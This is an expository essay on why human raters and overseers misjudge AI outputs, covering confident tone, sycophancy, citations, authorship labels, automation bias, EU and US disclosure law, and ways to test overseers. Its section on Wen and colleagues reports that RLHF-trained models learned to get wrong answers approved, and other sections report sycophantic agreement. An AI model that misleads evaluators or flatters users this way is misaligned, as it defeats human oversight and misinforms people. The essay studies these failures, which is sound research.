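Raters seem to give weight to tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write 1,500 product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some texts authoritative and others cautious. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The raters' instructions described every text as a chatbot's response and told those marking errors to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the texts themselves.

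| Version of the text | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the versions in the opposite order from the researchers. They found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which apparently contained the most. The researchers checked only about 60 texts of each version, so their percentages could easily be off by ten points, and they didn't consider their own marks strictly unbiased. The true order is therefore uncertain, but the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive texts.

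Haste explains part of this. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to read both texts and check each for seven kinds of error. But the time limits were no tighter for assertive texts, so haste alone does not explain why crowdworkers missed more errors in them. The most likely explanation is that they took an assertive tone as a sign of knowledge, as they might with a person. The assertive texts also tended to be longer and made more claims to check, which may have contributed.

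Raters also let a general impression affect particular judgements. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

Texts that sounded more assertive got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). The researchers could not tell whether sounding sure made people rate a text higher, or whether people found a text more assertive when they thought it was good. In a separate set of 900 texts, a factual error lowered the quality score much less than a refusal to answer did. Training a model on such scores would reward it more for always answering than for getting its facts right.

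### Answers that agree with the user

A second worry is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them when they shouldn't. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared, taken from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic. A language model described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then used a formula of the same form as Bradley and Terry's to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices.

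Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The real weights are therefore far smaller than the invented weight of 1.5 for tone, which would raise that chance from 50% to 82%.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions, such as that sitting close to the television causes blindness. They asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that explained the user's mistake and one that persuasively agreed with it. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. The test was demanding because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

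The crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else's message, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They couldn't look anything up, so when they didn't know the truth, they had to choose by how convincing each answer was. Their difficulty was mainly a lack of expertise, and a person judging a human expert in a field they don't know would have the same difficulty.

A more recent analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), finds a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. It points out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was sound, in three collections of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic collection,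 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew raters from five countries. In all three, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally.

The preference for agreement often appeared where agreement was appropriate, but in some datasets it also appeared when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For those claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic collection and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred answers that agreed less. All these raters were comparing AI answers, so knowing that they were judging a machine cannot explain the difference. Who the raters were and what they were asked to do evidently mattered more.

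Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that people who hold a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. They therefore expect the bias to be strongest when the same person writes the request and picks the answer. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own requests, so its large gap for invalid moral claims fits this idea. The overall gap fits less well, because it was slightly larger in the Anthropic collection, whose raters only judged as if they had written the requests. The two answers in an Arena vote also usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may have been better in other ways.

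Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play down those values. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect.

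### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how such training affects people's judgement. It compares how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading the model's choice and its argument. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

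The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks their evaluators tended to make.

| Task and source of the reward | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before → after |
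| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Approval of wrong answers rose even more, by 18 to 24 points, so the evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more generous to every answer. In one version of the reading task, they did worse than chance.

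The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). Error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

The error rate was already high before training, and lack of time probably explains much of it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read one, but the evaluators had three minutes for the passage, the question and the model's argument, so they had to rely heavily on how good the argument seemed.

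Evaluators approved more wrong answers because training had rewarded answers that resembled the ones people approve, whether or not they were correct. The time limit and the evaluators' abilities stayed the same, so neither explains the increase. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model only for being correct, its accuracy improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less.

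The models in this experiment were small even for 2024, and neither improved much at its task. A current model would get far more of these questions right, so evaluators would less often be wrong to approve its answers. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor the evaluator can easily find the right answer.

Shapira and colleagues found that choosing answers by their reward-model scores can increase or reduce agreement with a user's false beliefs, depending on the request. For each request, they used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers that accepted the user's false suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of requests. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those requests as the number of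 answers grew, and less common on the rest.

### Correcting the votes for style

Voters favour length and formatting, which are easier to measure than tone and agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that training greatly amplifies people's slight preference for length. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and AI judges rely too much on length, style and formatting, partly because of quirks in their training data.

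Chatbot Arena now corrects its ranking for some of this. *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method, explains that the correction adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γz)))

Here z measures how much the answers differ in length and in how many headings, list items and bold passages they contain, and γ is the weight voters give to those differences. The analysis estimates γ from the votes and then ranks the models by r alone, as if their answers had looked alike. This ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

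In the invented example, a similar correction for tone would remove the 1.5 points for confidence. The right answer would then lead by 1 point and win 73% of the time. But the real correction does not measure confidence or agreement, so an answer can still gain votes by sounding sure. It also changes only the ranking. Voters are still as easily impressed, and a developer who trains on their uncorrected choices will still reward length.

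The correction may remove some real merit, since bold type can help a reader find the answer and a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 French votes across 116 models and finds that bold text and a varied vocabulary are the features most consistently associated with winning. It notes that earlier work on style could not settle whether such preferences are a bias or a response to quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that reduced a reward model's preference for length but also made it worse at predicting human choices. In another dataset, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence.

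Citations are a clearer test because a reader can check whether a source supports the claim beside it. *Search Arena* (2025) reports people's votes on answers from models that search the web. Citations that supported a claim increased an answer's appeal by 0.29 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and irrelevant ones increased it by almost as much, 0.27. People seem to have taken a citation's presence as evidence that the model had found support for its claim. They could have discovered the mistake by opening the link, so the error was partly a failure to check.

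Voters on scientific questions were more careful. In *SciArena* (2025), people compared answers based on the scientific literature and preferred those whose citations matched the claims. Length had a weight of 0.141 in their votes, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that people judging research answers penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, and preferred fewer but more varied citations. All of these voters knew they were judging machines, so that can't explain why some were more careful. They may have known the subject better or cared more about getting it right.

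### Telling raters who wrote the text

People who rate text to train a model almost always know that a machine wrote it, so their choices can't show how they would judge it if they didn't know. Experiments can test this by randomly varying whether a text is labeled as written by a person or a machine. Most of these experiments ask people to rate one text at a time, so a general tendency to rate machine-labeled text lower would show up in the ratings.

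The experiment on relationship advice in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* varied both the real author and the stated one. People rated the quality of advice 3.60 on average when it was labeled as AI and 3.91 when it was labeled as human. They nevertheless preferred advice that a language model had actually written, rating it 4.05 compared with 3.46 for human advice. This advantage did not differ significantly between the labels. The AI label thus lowered ratings without clearly changing which advice people preferred, roughly as the invented rater took 2 points off both answers.

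Replies that agreed with the reader produced a similar result. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 801 people to imagine a personal conflict in which, according to online readers, they were in the wrong. Each person read a reply that either took their side or didn't, labelled as coming from an AI or from another person. An AI had written all the replies, and the wording was the same under both labels.

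People who read the agreeable reply rated themselves about 1.6 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about 1 point less willing to make amends. Neither effect differed significantly between replies labeled as human and those labeled as machine-written. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that people generally trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it. The machine label apparently lowered trust in the reply without weakening the effect of its agreement, though an experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference.

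The participants were imagining themselves as users, not choosing answers for training, but users' ratings can also serve as training data. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people rated agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not take their side. This was true both when they imagined a conflict and when they discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot.

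In other experiments, labels mainly raised ratings of work that was said to be human. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to evaluate arguments that contained fallacies. Among the 415 who correctly remembered the label, the average rating was 3.90 for "human", 3.14 for "AI" and 3.02 with no label, so the AI label did not make people more critical than having no label. The label's effect on how logical an argument seemed also varied with the fallacy.

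Labels may matter less for fiction. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant differences between short stories labelled human (4.72), labelled AI (4.52) or left unlabelled (4.37). But readers still guess who wrote a text when the author is hidden. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, before saying who they thought had written each one. According to its subtitle, when people love AI-generated art, "they think a human made it". Readers who assume that a good text must be human have little reason to mark down the texts that impress them most, even if a machine wrote them.

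A discount no longer cancels out when only one of two texts carries an AI label. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) swapped the labels on human and AI texts in a test of literary style, and people and AI evaluators both shifted their choices towards the texts labelled human. Such a label helps only when the machine wrote the wrong answer. In the invented example, taking half a point off the wrong, confident answer would reduce its chance of winning from 62% to 50%, but taking half a point off the right, hesitant answer would raise the wrong answer's chance to 73%.

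None of these experiments varied the label, the tone and the correctness of the answers together. An experiment that did would show directly whether people give less weight to a confident tone when they know they are judging a machine. It would need right and wrong answers in each tone, and raters who learned which were right only after rating them.

### Too much credit, too little time or too little knowledge

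Raters most clearly credited a model with too much when they missed errors in assertive texts. The same people, with the same instructions, found more errors when the text sounded unsure, although it probably contained fewer. Accepting an irrelevant citation as support is a similar mistake, because the rater assumes the model had a reason to include it. Even in these cases, the raters may have credited the model with knowing its subject without thinking it understood anything in a deeper sense.

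Raters may choose a persuasive falsehood over a correction when they can't look up the facts, or misjudge an argument about a passage they had no time to read. The first mistake comes mostly from lack of knowledge and the second from lack of time, and a rater could make both while regarding the model as a mere text generator. Raters also don't need any view about the model to like a reply because it takes their side, or to prefer bold headings.

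Some rating errors come from inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of requests. Reminding such raters that they are judging a machine would not give them a settled opinion.

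Expert raters help separate these causes, because expertise should correct a lack of knowledge but not necessarily a habit of trusting confident language. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists tested AI answers about scholarly papers. They checked whether the answers referred to the right parts of a paper. Most preferred an admission that the model lacked information over an unreliable attempt at an answer, but Hosking's crowdworkers gave cautious texts the lowest quality scores. The specialists knew the subject and were deliberately testing the system, so they could see the problems a confident but unreliable answer would have caused them.

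Experts also agree with each other more than ordinary raters do. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared ratings of AI emotional support for soothing, reframing and endorsing. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none beyond chance, agreement was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 between pairs of experts, but only 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 among ordinary raters, for whom it was measured slightly differently. The ordinary raters' average ratings agreed moderately with the experts' (0.53, 0.51 and 0.41), so averaging evidently removes some of the noise, but it would not remove a bias that most of the raters share. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gives examples of crowd raters scoring messages as more empathic than experts did.

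Expertise helped least with endorsement, the quality closest to sycophancy. Even the experts often disagreed about it, so replacing ordinary raters with specialists would still mean training a reward model on conflicting ratings of when to side with the user.

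## What helps overseers beyond being told they face a machine

Raters judge a model's answers so that its developer can improve it, while overseers are responsible for checking, approving or stopping what an AI system does once it is in use. Overseers include clerks who confirm face-recognition matches and editors who decide whether to publish AI-written articles. They know they are dealing with a machine because their job is to check it, but they can still approve its mistakes.

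### Accepting the output in place of a check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead an overseer to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Researchers documented it in aviation long before today's chatbots. Pilots don't think of an autopilot as a colleague, so the bias can occur without people treating the machine as a person, although a friendly manner may make it worse.

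Overseers who check less are partly making a sensible choice to save effort. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time and each check takes five minutes. An overseer who checks everything will find, on average, one error in every 50 cases, after more than four hours of work. As the system improves, checks find errors less often, and the overseer gets less practice at recognizing them.

The population quiz run by Colombatto and colleagues shows why following advice need not reduce errors. The advice was as accurate as the participants' own first answers, so when the two conflicted, the advice was right only about half the time. If the advice's mistakes were unrelated to the participants' mistakes, the two conflicted on about 47 of every 100 questions. Participants switched in 58% of those cases, which would have corrected about 14 wrong answers and spoiled about 14 right ones. This is consistent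 with their error rate, which barely changed from 38%. If the advice had been worse, switching just as often would have raised the error rate.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, must supply them in a form that lets overseers do five things:

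- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it

The second item resembles a machine label because it is equally true of every output. It gives an overseer a reason to be stricter about accepting outputs, but no clue about which ones are wrong. It could help her tell right outputs from wrong ones only by making her look harder at each case, if she has the time and knowledge to do so. The knowledge required by the first item is more useful, provided that "capacities and limitations" means error rates on particular kinds of case.

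The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address two causes of automation bias, the system's design and the context of its use. A provider can design a readable screen, for example, but the employer decides how many cases an overseer must review in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier also consider the awareness requirement hard to enforce. An inspector cannot observe whether an overseer is aware of a bias, but could count how many known errors the overseer approves.

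For remote biometric identification, the Act goes further and forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each accepts 90% of right matches and 60% of wrong ones, like the unlabelled judge invented at the start. If they judge independently, they will both accept 81% of right matches and 36% of wrong ones. Discrimination improves, with d' rising from 1.03 to about 1.24, but the pair rejects 19% of right matches, compared with 10% for one person. If 900 of 1,000 matches are right, total mistakes rise from 150 to 207.

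That can still be worthwhile if a false match does far more harm than a missed one. It depends on the two people making different mistakes, which is less likely if both have seen the system's result before looking at the faces. The law allows exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could be especially harmful.

None of these oversight rules applies yet. They were due to apply to the systems on the Act's main list of sensitive uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems placed on the market before 2 December 2027 are covered only if someone substantially modifies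 them after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

### Disclosure and reminders

Under *Article 50* of the AI Act, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and that the exception for obvious cases should be read narrowly. One purpose it gives is to let people "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly".

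Labelling a system as a machine does little to help people match their trust to its accuracy, because the label stays the same however accurate the system is. One label modelled on the European rules left a chatbot just as persuasive as it was without the label.

The same article requires labels on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission says that a spelling check does not count as review. Readers of the unlabelled text depend entirely on the reviewer, who is as tempted as any other overseer to approve a fluent draft.

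Two American states also require reminders during a conversation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires AI companions to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Someone who chats for two hours every evening would therefore see only the opening notice. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the effective date as 5 November 2025.

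California's rule is narrower for adults. A companion chatbot's operator must give notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must also give a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. A further California law, signed on 10 September 2026, expands the protection of minors and requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. The bills signed that day also include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. These limits apply even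 if a child forgets that the chatbot is a machine.

### Reminding people of what they already know

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argued for reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people know the chatbot is an AI but start to treat it as a person and become attached, and that a reminder interrupts this process. His view is close to the social-actors account, though Reeves and Nass would have expected the interruption to work only briefly.

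In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that reminding people a chatbot is not human may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* gives their reasons. In several studies, people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached even though they knew their companions were not human. Many confide in a chatbot because they believe that, not being human, it will not judge or tease them. Confiding is known to increase closeness, so a reminder might encourage the attachment it is supposed to prevent.

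The two researchers worry more that reminders could cause distress. Some users draw comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is not a person. For someone who feels supported by nothing else, a reminder that the chatbot isn't human could deepen the isolation. The researchers warn that, in the most extreme cases, it might contribute to thoughts of suicide, and they suggest pausing reminders during the most emotional conversations.

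Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that Replika users had become very distressed when their chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. That is a reason for concern, but erratic behaviour differs from a standard notice that appears on a schedule. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has recommended building in such notices.

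The evidence for the confiding mechanism is also indirect. Zhou and colleagues pooled studies of short encounters, which show no sign that people disclose more when they think they are talking to a machine. But these studies are weak evidence about someone who has talked to a companion chatbot for a year.

The argument also has some tension in it. If users constantly have the fact in mind, a reminder should do neither good nor harm. If a reminder upsets them, it must bring back something they had set aside, which is what Bores wants it to do. Both sides could be partly right, because a reminder can sadden a person and leave them just as attached.

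A trial could settle much of this by randomly varying whether existing users receive reminders, and whether those reminders say that the chatbot is not human or only suggest a break. California's wording does both, so comparing users with and without it would not show which part mattered. Laestadius points out that it would be hard to get ethical approval for research on people in crisis, and that the chatbot companies hold the relevant data. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo also calls for research on the wording. The article describes New York's notice as also stating that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", but Section 1702 requires only the statement that the user is not communicating with a human. The difference matters for a trial because many users who know that a chatbot isn't human may be unsure whether it can feel emotion. Laestadius observes that people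 can know the former and still feel that the chatbot is "a bit sentient".

Experiments on persuasion or attachment don't justify letting chatbots pose as people, because the case for disclosure rests on people's interest in not being deceived. Laestadius would prohibit a chatbot from lying about what it is, and the European Commission justifies disclosure partly by the risks of fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. Someone who believes that a human counsellor is typing may also assume a duty of confidentiality, which companion chatbots do not have. A notice at the start corrects these mistakes, even if it doesn't help the user judge the advice.

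### "Chat, but verify"

*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, compared reminders about an AI system with checks on its answers in a preregistered online experiment. The researchers asked 477 participants to help test what they called a new AI health assistant, so nobody could mistake it for a human adviser.

Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared set and received false information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives as an example the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant's style was either highly conversational or less so. The experiment combined each style with one of four arrangements, which makes about 60 people per combination:

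- **No option.** Participants saw the answer alone.
- **Warning.** A small icon warned that the information might be incorrect.
- **Required check.** Participants had to click a verification button before they could proceed.
- **Optional check.** Participants could click the button if they wished.

The buttons let participants find out whether evidence supported the answer. Afterwards participants rated how credible they found the assistant and its information.

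People trusted the more conversational assistant more, even when its claims were absurd. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants checked.

Liao and Sundar attribute the effect of style to the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotion. A conversational style made people less likely to apply this assumption. In an earlier conference abstract on the same 477 people, they instead emphasized a sense of social presence. The two explanations are compatible, but the change suggests that the effect of style is better established than the reason for it.

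The icon probably failed because its warning, like a machine label, applies to every answer a chatbot gives, whereas the button gave people information about the specific claim they were reading. If so, the missing evidence lowered their trust, and the click mattered because it showed them that the evidence was missing.

However, the people who chose to click may already have been more sceptical. Suppose half of the participants are sceptics who would rate the answer 3 out of 7, half are trusting people who would rate it 5, and checking changes nobody's mind. If only the sceptics click, clickers average 3, while people without the option, a mix of both groups, average 4. Checking would then seem to lower trust by a point even though it had no effect. Non-clickers would average 5, higher than people without the option, and that difference is one way to detect the problem.

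When checking is optional, people are likely to self-select, and those who most need to check may be the least likely to do so. In one experiment, people could check the answers of a warm or a neutral chatbot. Their decision depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots and hardly on the answer itself, with some people checking regardless and others trusting by default.

The required check avoids self-selection, because chance decided who had to click. The fairest test compares everyone required to check with everyone who had no option to check. A second test compares everyone offered the optional check, whether or not they clicked, with the same no-option group. McVerry reports that users who could verify were more sceptical, which suggests that verification helps, but combines people who clicked the required and optional buttons when reporting the drop in trust.

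Since every answer in the experiment was false, lower trust was always an improvement. A button that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result. Repeating the experiment with an equal number of true answers would show whether people who check answers still believe the true ones. They probably would if the check finds the supporting evidence, but a slow or confusing check might leave them doubting true and false answers alike.

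### Deciding first

Hiding the system's answer until the overseer has decided keeps it from influencing her first judgement, but doesn't help her decide what to do when the system's answer differs from hers. Participants in the population quiz answered first and still spoiled about as many answers as they corrected. Deciding first helps most when a disagreement leads to a proper check.

Suppose an overseer must make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and looking up a case always reveals the right answer. On her own judgment she would be right on 80% of them, and the AI would be right on 90%. Their mistakes are unrelated. They then disagree on 260 cases, of which the AI is right on 180 and she is right on 80. Both are wrong on another 20, but because they agree on those, she has no sign of the error.

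| What the overseer does | Wrong decisions | Cases looked up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relies on her own judgement | 200 | 0 |
| Accepts every AI answer | 100 | 0 |
| Decides first, then switches in 58% of disagreements | 142 | 0 |
| Decides first, then looks up every disagreement | 20 | 260 |
| Looks up every case | 0 | 1,000 |

If she switches in 58% of disagreements without being able to tell who is right, as the quiz participants seem to have done, she makes more mistakes than if she had accepted everything, because most of the AI answers she overrules are right. If she instead looks up the answer whenever they disagree, she removes 80 of the AI's 100 errors.

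These methods take time. If deciding takes two minutes and looking something up takes ten, the fourth method takes about 77 hours and the last about 167. An employer who bought the system to save time may object to both. The gain also shrinks if the overseer and the AI make the same mistakes. If she would make 60 of the AI's 100 errors on her own, disagreements can reveal only the other 40. Seeing the AI's answer first would probably lead to more shared mistakes, which is why it should be hidden until she has given hers.

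Looking something up doesn't always reveal the truth, either. In the experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, people who consulted other AI sources gave more accurate answers, but people who used an ordinary web search did not. The sources may not explain this difference, since people chose their own, and a second AI could repeat the first one's error. Voters in Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones. Checking evidence helps overseers tell correct claims from false ones only if they open the source and can judge whether it supports the claim. Wen's evaluators had too little time even to read the passage, so telling them to check it would have helped little.

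### Plainer answers

Developers could also make the system less charming. Liao and Sundar's results suggest that a less conversational style would lower trust in false health claims, and the experiment with warm and neutral chatbots links warmth to more agreement with wrong answers. But a plain style applied to every answer might also lower trust in the correct ones. If so, it would mainly raise the threshold for accepting any answer, and patients might ignore sound advice because of its flat tone.

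Wording that matches the model's confidence is more promising, since it helped users tell right answers from wrong ones in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. However, users will sometimes reject correct answers that are worded hesitantly, or spend time checking them. The wording is also only as useful as the measure of confidence behind it. Shortening explanations would lose little, because the extra length in those experiments made users more confident but no better at judging the answers.

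### Feedback and tests on known cases

An overseer who never learns the outcome of her decisions can't tell whether she trusts the system too much. If feedback on past errors shows her that a chatbot is much more reliable at correcting grammar than at answering questions about voting, she can accept its grammar corrections quickly and look up the answers about voting. She then gets better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones, even if she is no better at judging which of two voting answers is right.

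To compile a record of an AI's errors, someone has to establish the right answers, which may take months if the outcome is a patient's recovery or a borrower's repayment. Biswas and colleagues found that people learn slowly from experience with an AI, so an overseer may need to be shown the error rates. The record goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

An employer can measure how well an overseer judges a machine's outputs by mixing cases with established answers into her ordinary work and counting how many right and wrong outputs she accepts. The planted cases must include both right and wrong outputs. If they are all errors, an overseer who rejects everything scores 100%, and the test trains her to be suspicious.

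A few cases are not enough to measure how often an overseer accepts errors. If she accepts 6 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. If she accepts 30 of 100, the range is 21% to 40%. With as many right outputs as wrong ones, the larger test takes 200 cases, or more than 13 hours at four minutes each. An employer can spread this over several months, and must make sure that nobody acts on a planted error. Seeing which errors she accepted could teach the overseer what to look for, though testing alone gives her no new skill. The employer can also use the results to see whether an added check or a longer time limit makes any difference.

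The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. An overseer who reliably catches planted arithmetic slips might still approve a coherent argument for the wrong answer, as Wen's evaluators often did. Whoever writes the test therefore needs examples of errors that earlier overseers missed.
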